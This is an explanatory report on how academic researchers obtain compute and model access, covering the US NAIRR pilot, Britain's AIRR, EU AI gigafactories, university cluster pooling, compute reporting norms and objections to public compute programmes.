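In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from US copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks so that they could test AI models for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office recommended against it, concluding that the obstacles came mainly from the platforms' control of their own services. Even with an exemption, a company could have closed a researcher's account.

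Companies also run programmes that give academics free or cheap use of their models. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined why a researcher who wins such access may still be unable to use it. Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the distance between winning access and getting an institution's permission to use it. The study covers ten programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026, six of them run by frontier labs. AI models helped to code the content of each programme's public documents in two separate passes.

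Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements for universities, but both passes found only three across all ten programmes. Nine programmes stated who could apply. The documents had much less to say about what happened after an award:

- Six did not say how long access would last.
- Seven reported no measure of use or results.
- Between five and seven did not say who was responsible for how the access was used.
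- Eight or nine did not clearly establish that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by the university.

The last figure includes unclear cases, so it does not mean that researchers met an obstacle in eight or nine programmes. The two passes also agreed only weakly on this question.

Lavinda's experience shows how access can be delayed. A provider awarded the research group a 25-seat workspace, but university policy required a review even for free AI tools. Lavinda asked for permission to use the workspace with students, and only with public or otherwise unrestricted information. The system issued a ticket, but 18 days later nobody had replied substantively. This is one case over a short period, and the university had not refused. A university with an established review process might have approved the request quickly, so two groups with the same award can have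 very different access.

The missing approval was unrelated to a shortage of chips. If the approval had come immediately, the group could have used the model and tested its behaviour, but the seats would not have given it access to the weights, the checkpoints or the training tasks.

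## What would widen access, and how far have public programmes got?

Research groups need chips to train their own models, even when a company lets them use its model. Governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union now give some researchers free computing time on public machines. The largest awards would cover most of the RL experiments that universities have struggled to run, but these awards are few, and researchers in every other science compete for the same machines. Universities can also pool the clusters they own, and researchers can change what they expect of each other's papers.

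### The United States

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, and other federal agencies and companies contribute machines, software and credits. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

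Much of the NAIRR pilot's computing power comes from machines that universities already ran for NSF. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists about 1,360 H100-generation GPUs and 870 A100s at six computing centres, along with older chips. Harvard's Kempner cluster alone has 808 H100-generation GPUs. Scientists in other fields also use the federal machines, so NAIRR projects get only part of their computing time.

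Researchers at eligible organisations of any size in the United States can apply, for most machines regardless of citizenship. The work must involve AI, and they must publish the results openly. At least two reviewers read each three-page proposal, and a committee matches successful proposals to machines. Applicants should get a decision within three months. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks, and the team then has a year to use its computing time. Start-up requests get an answer within two weeks, but cover only one machine for up to three months.

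Demand for the pilot is high, with more than 600 requests received and 350 approved projects under way by April 2025 (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). The acceptance rate may be higher than the ratio of these two figures, because some requests were probably still under review. Antypas, who directed the NSF office responsible, also noted that access might need to be faster and that the largest projects might need consortia.

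Company donations help, but they are less dependable. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had promised one million H100 GPU-hours, enough for ten runs the size of the largest in the ScaleRL study. However, in their January 2026 list, Dahan and colleagues mark the contributions from Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's clouds as "on pause".

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The new operations centre will run a single portal, coordinate the suppliers and support users. Bruch's list of its tasks does not include buying chips. NSF also plans regional hubs to extend access and train users.

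**Fit with RL.** Reviewers want applicants to calculate in advance how much computing they need, which is difficult when training runs often fail. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, show a sample request for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, partly to train policies for physical hardware. Earlier experiments had taken about 1,000 GPU-hours and two to three weeks. The request comes to 72,000 GPU-hours, which would occupy all 48 A100s listed for that system for two months, but the applicants do not explain how they got from 1,000 to 72,000. Michael and Middelkoop use it as an example of what reviewers reject. A better request, to test two reward schemes with training runs as long as JustRL's, might include this sum:

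2 reward schemes × 3 seeds × 11,520 GPU-hours = 69,120 GPU-hours

Applicants would still have to justify extra time for failed runs. Shared clusters commonly stop a job after a day or two, so a two-week run has to save its progress and restart several times. In RL this can mean saving the network's weights, the record of past play and the state of every simulator.

NAIRR mostly lists CPU and GPU systems separately. This suits RL on language models, where GPUs do most of the computation, but not a system like IMPALA, in which hundreds of CPU cores feed one GPU. Texas A&M's ACES, which lets users combine different processors, is an exception. Smaller projects can fit more easily. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, Cornell researchers used a start-up allocation to train and test AI systems in KnotGym, a simulated world for tying and untying knots, and presented the work at NeurIPS.

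### Who uses the national systems?

Most users of American national systems work at universities that already do a lot of research. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the top tier in the standard American classification, made up about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Access differs more in who becomes a user than in how much time each user gets, since the average R1 user received about 1.2 times as much time as the average user elsewhere.

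R1 universities employ many of the researchers who need large computers, so these figures do not prove that the allocation process is unfair. They also end just before the NAIRR pilot began. But writing a good proposal takes time and experience, and Allen and Taufer point out that researchers at poorer institutions often have less administrative help and more teaching. Among R1 universities, median spending on computing research was $6.1 million at those in states that qualify for a federal programme to build research capacity, and $14.9 million at the others.

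ACCESS, the main NSF programme for allocating time on these systems, has funding only until 2027. Its replacement could prioritise first-time users, as one British access route already does.

### Britain

The main machine in Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each combines a GPU of the H100 generation with a 72-core CPU. That pairing is convenient for RL with simulators, although some simulators need rebuilding for this type of CPU. In October 2026 the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) replaced Dawn with Zenith on the list of machines open to applicants. Both are at Cambridge, and Zenith is newer and built with AMD.

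Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes. The last column shows how many chips each award could keep running continuously.

| Route | Open to | GPU-hours | Period | Chips running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in any sector | up to 10,000 | 3 months | about 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized businesses | up to 20,000 | 3 months | about 9 |
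| AI open access | UK organisations working in priority areas | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | about 6–320 |

Gateway applicants can expect access about a month after applying, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Staff sort applications into three tiers and serve the top tier first, giving priority to people who have not used AIRR before and drawing lots where necessary. The award amounts to little more than the four GPUs a typical academic can already use, though the chips are faster. If the chips are counted as equal, the award is just too small for a JustRL run, but users who have used 90% of their hours can ask for another 50%.

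The open access route is large enough for research that few universities could otherwise attempt. Its largest award would cover the 608,000 GPU-hours needed to compare two graders in six runs the size of R1-Zero. However, the 2026 call offered only about 8 million GPU-hours, enough for five awards of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum. Applicants review each other's proposals, and a lottery decides some of the awards (*AI open access call*, 2026). The call closed on 17 July, and projects could start from 24 August.

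Some of the rules are a poor fit for RL research. Usage quotas could prevent a team from briefly using hundreds of chips at once, and the government can pause a project to make room for urgent national work. The priority areas are scientific fields such as fusion, materials and medicine, so a study of reward hacking would have to qualify under a broader heading that includes new algorithms and software tools.

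A government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, published in November 2026, judged AIRR's first phase a success. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that 43 universities had run 414 projects, and that about two fifths of users credited AIRR with new innovations, products or services. A survey of users leaves out applicants who failed to get computing time, so it is weak evidence about how easy it is to get access. The evaluation found that capacity met demand during the period it studied, but it also found early signs of a shortage as the government opened more access routes, including one for start-ups.

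The government has pledged more than £1 billion to make AIRR 20 times as large by 2030, but demand may grow faster. A separate report by the consultancy Technopolis, which Salmon also describes, forecasts that demand will grow roughly 30-fold, from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The starting figure looks too high for Britain alone, since 33 billion GPU-hours would require about 3.8 million H100s running all year, around a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But if the growth rate is nearly right, a twentyfold expansion would leave AIRR meeting a smaller share of demand than it does now.

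### The European Union

The EU is working on AI factories and larger AI gigafactories. AI factories combine public supercomputers with support for users, especially small companies. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a partnership between the EU and participating countries, is overseeing 19 of them in 16 countries and puts the investment at €2.6 billion. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI factories. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200s, so by that measure a gigafactory would need at least 72,000–96,000 chips.

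No AI gigafactory exists yet. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says that up to seven will be selected in early 2027 and start operating within 18 months. The organisers have since moved one deadline from November 2026 to February 2027 so that member states can settle their budgets. Researchers are therefore unlikely to use a gigafactory before the second half of 2028.

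Industry will build and run the EU's seven planned AI gigafactories, which governments will not own, and the EU and member states will buy computing time in advance. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports up to €500 million in EU money for each of four projects and up to €1 billion for each of three larger ones. The EU also expects more than €20 billion in private investment. This arrangement attracts more capital than a public laboratory could, but it puts researchers in competition with paying customers. The announcement lists researchers among the users but emphasises start-ups and smaller firms, and it promises universities no fixed share.

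The plan could also leave Europe dependent on large non-European cloud providers, although it aims to make Europe independent of them. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI association, asked EuroHPC to exclude consortia in which such providers have a dominant or controlling position.

### Pooling university clusters

A university's cluster is busy at some times and partly idle at others, so sharing it can shorten the wait for everyone. Suppose ten groups each have eight GPUs and use them 40% of the time. A job of 2,000 GPU-hours would take 250 hours on one group's eight GPUs. If the groups pooled all 80, an average of 48 would be idle, and the job would take about 42 hours on those.

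The benefit of pooling machines depends on the groups being busy at different times. Researchers in the same field often need their machines in the same weeks before a conference deadline, so a pool works better when several disciplines share it than when only RL groups do.

Pooling computers across sites suits some RL work, such as runs with different seeds or settings, which do not need to communicate. Training a single large model requires constant fast exchange of data between chips, so universities need a cluster in one place to do it. In New York, a group of universities and the state launched a shared computing centre of this kind, Empire AI, in 2024. The University of Utah has linked its 264 H200s to the state's education network, which makes it easier to move data between its cluster and other computers in the state.

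Larry Klosowski, who founded a shared-computing company and so has an interest in the idea, wants NSF's new operations centre to broker spare computing time at universities. A university would put its own researchers first and limit the outside work it accepts. In *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Klosowski (2026) argues that a host that pays for electricity and staff but gets little back has no reason to continue. Agreements would therefore need to specify a return, such as computing time, use of the resulting model or part of the research funding. Klosowski suggests starting with a small round of projects and publishing the costs.

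### Reporting compute and comparing at equal budgets

Changing research practice would cost far less than buying new machines. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues called for compute reporting in 2018, but only about 17% of the foundation-model papers studied by Hao and colleagues gave the number of GPUs. NeurIPS now has authors complete a checklist that covers what hardware each experiment used and whether the whole project took more compute than the paper reports. For RL, a useful report would include the chip model, the number of CPU cores, the hours per run and the number of runs, including tuning and failures. Reporting lets a small group find out whether it can afford to repeat a result before it tries, although it does not give anyone more chips.

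It also makes fairer comparisons possible. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score from a randomly chosen setting is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The expected best score after trying n settings is

100 × n / (n + 1)

A laboratory that tries 50 settings for its new method and five for the old one should expect best scores of about 98 and 83, even if the new method is no better. Giving both methods the same budget, including for tuning, removes this unfair advantage.

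To compare algorithms on equal budgets, researchers would have to agree on what the budget measures. Equal numbers of game steps favour algorithms that do a lot of arithmetic on each step. Equal GPU-hours favour efficient software, and FLOP counts usually leave out the simulator's computation. The winner can also change with the size of the budget, as it did with some of the training recipes in the ScaleRL study. A curve of scores at several budgets is therefore more informative than a single comparison, and small groups can contribute the low-budget results. Companies may still refuse to publish their figures because they treat compute details as commercially sensitive.

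### MineRL's compute cap

Competition organisers can set the budget themselves. The MineRL competition, first held at NeurIPS in 2019, challenged teams to train an agent to obtain a diamond in the building game Minecraft. This takes a long series of steps, such as collecting wood, making tools and mining iron. Each agent could take at most 8 million steps in the game, about 111 hours of play at normal speed, and train for at most four days on one machine with six CPU cores and one data-centre GPU:

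1 GPU × 4 days × 24 hours = 96 GPU-hours

To make up for the small budget, the organisers supplied more than 60 million recorded frames of people playing. In the final round they ran each team's training code from scratch on a version of the game with altered graphics, so a team could not win by submitting a network it had secretly trained on a large cluster.

The cap encouraged teams to learn from human play instead of using more hardware, but no team obtained a diamond. In 2022 OpenAI published a Minecraft model that could make diamond tools after RL. Training the underlying model on videos of people playing had taken 720 V100s about nine days, or about 156,000 GPU-hours, roughly 1,600 times MineRL's limit. Capped competitions therefore help researchers find efficient methods but reveal little about what the most capable system can do.

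The limit also covered only the final training run, so a rich team could test hundreds of ideas on its own cluster before submitting one. Pre-trained models create another loophole. In 2022 the organisers of BASALT, a related Minecraft competition, let entrants start from OpenAI's model. This gave small teams a model they could not have trained themselves, but the compute used to train it fell outside any limit on their own training.

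### Accepting small-scale evidence

Reviewers increase the computing time a study needs when they ask for more experiments. A Beyond The Rainbow study with four seeds takes 10 days on a fast desktop if it covers five Atari games, but 120 days if reviewers insist on 60. Obando-Ceron and Castro's experiments on small tasks reached the same main conclusion about Rainbow as DeepMind's, which supports accepting such tasks for some purposes.

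A method that brings no clear gain on miniature games can still help on full-size ones, as Munchausen RL did. Reviewers could reasonably accept a small experiment as evidence of how a method works, or that it can fail, but ask for larger runs to support a claim that it is the best method at scale. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already asks reviewers to judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and does not require record scores. Accepting small experiments only helps if researchers' employers value the resulting papers.

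### Objections to public compute

**Public machines age quickly.** CSET estimated in 2024 that NAIRR's initial machines had the capacity of about 5,000 H100s. One supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5% of this and was due to close that October. The rest equalled about 625 H100s. In Britain, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings in a year, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

A machine that has fallen in the rankings can still be useful. Many RL experiments depend more on the CPU than on the latest GPU, and a gaming desktop ran Beyond The Rainbow faster than a server with an H100. Age matters more for language models, which need the memory and speed of recent chips. If a public programme buys computing time, as the EU plans to do, the operator is responsible for replacing old hardware, but the public has no machine when the contract ends.

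**Governments cannot match company spending.** NSF's five-year award for the operations centre would pay for less than a day and a half of Anthropic's research compute in early 2026. Twenty supercomputers the size of Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips, while OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) describes British funding as an alternative to competing with large technology companies on cash and compute.

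Whether this objection is decisive depends on what the computing time is for. No public programme described here could keep a university level with a frontier lab. Checking a claim about RL takes much less computing, and even the six-run experiment on graders would cost about $1.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A programme could support several such experiments a year if it concentrated its computing time on a few projects, but that would leave less for the hundreds of small groups that need a few thousand hours each. National machines are already overstretched in Australia, where academics are turning to private facilities that may not suit their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026).

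**Public compute could spread dangerous capabilities.** Someone could use an award to train an open-weight model for cyberattacks, and NAIRR's rule that results must be open could help others copy the work. But refusing the award would not stop a determined group, since renting 10,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour costs about $20,000. A public programme at least knows who its users are and what they have proposed to do.

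A public programme can also choose projects that make AI safer. NSF gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" in NAIRR's first call for proposals. The pilot has since supported a University of Louisiana at Lafayette team that showed how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. It also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers examine the internal workings of large models. Such work can help attackers as well as defenders, so someone has to weigh each project's risks. The large British call includes responsible research among its criteria. NAIRR's six published review criteria include feasibility and need, but none mentions misuse.

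By January 2026 NAIRR's focus areas had grown to six, one of which covered interpretability, security and trust along with scientific discovery. The committee that matches projects to machines includes representatives of the companies that donate resources, which matters to researchers who want to scrutinise a company's model. Applicants who ask only for government machines can have their proposals hidden from the donor companies.
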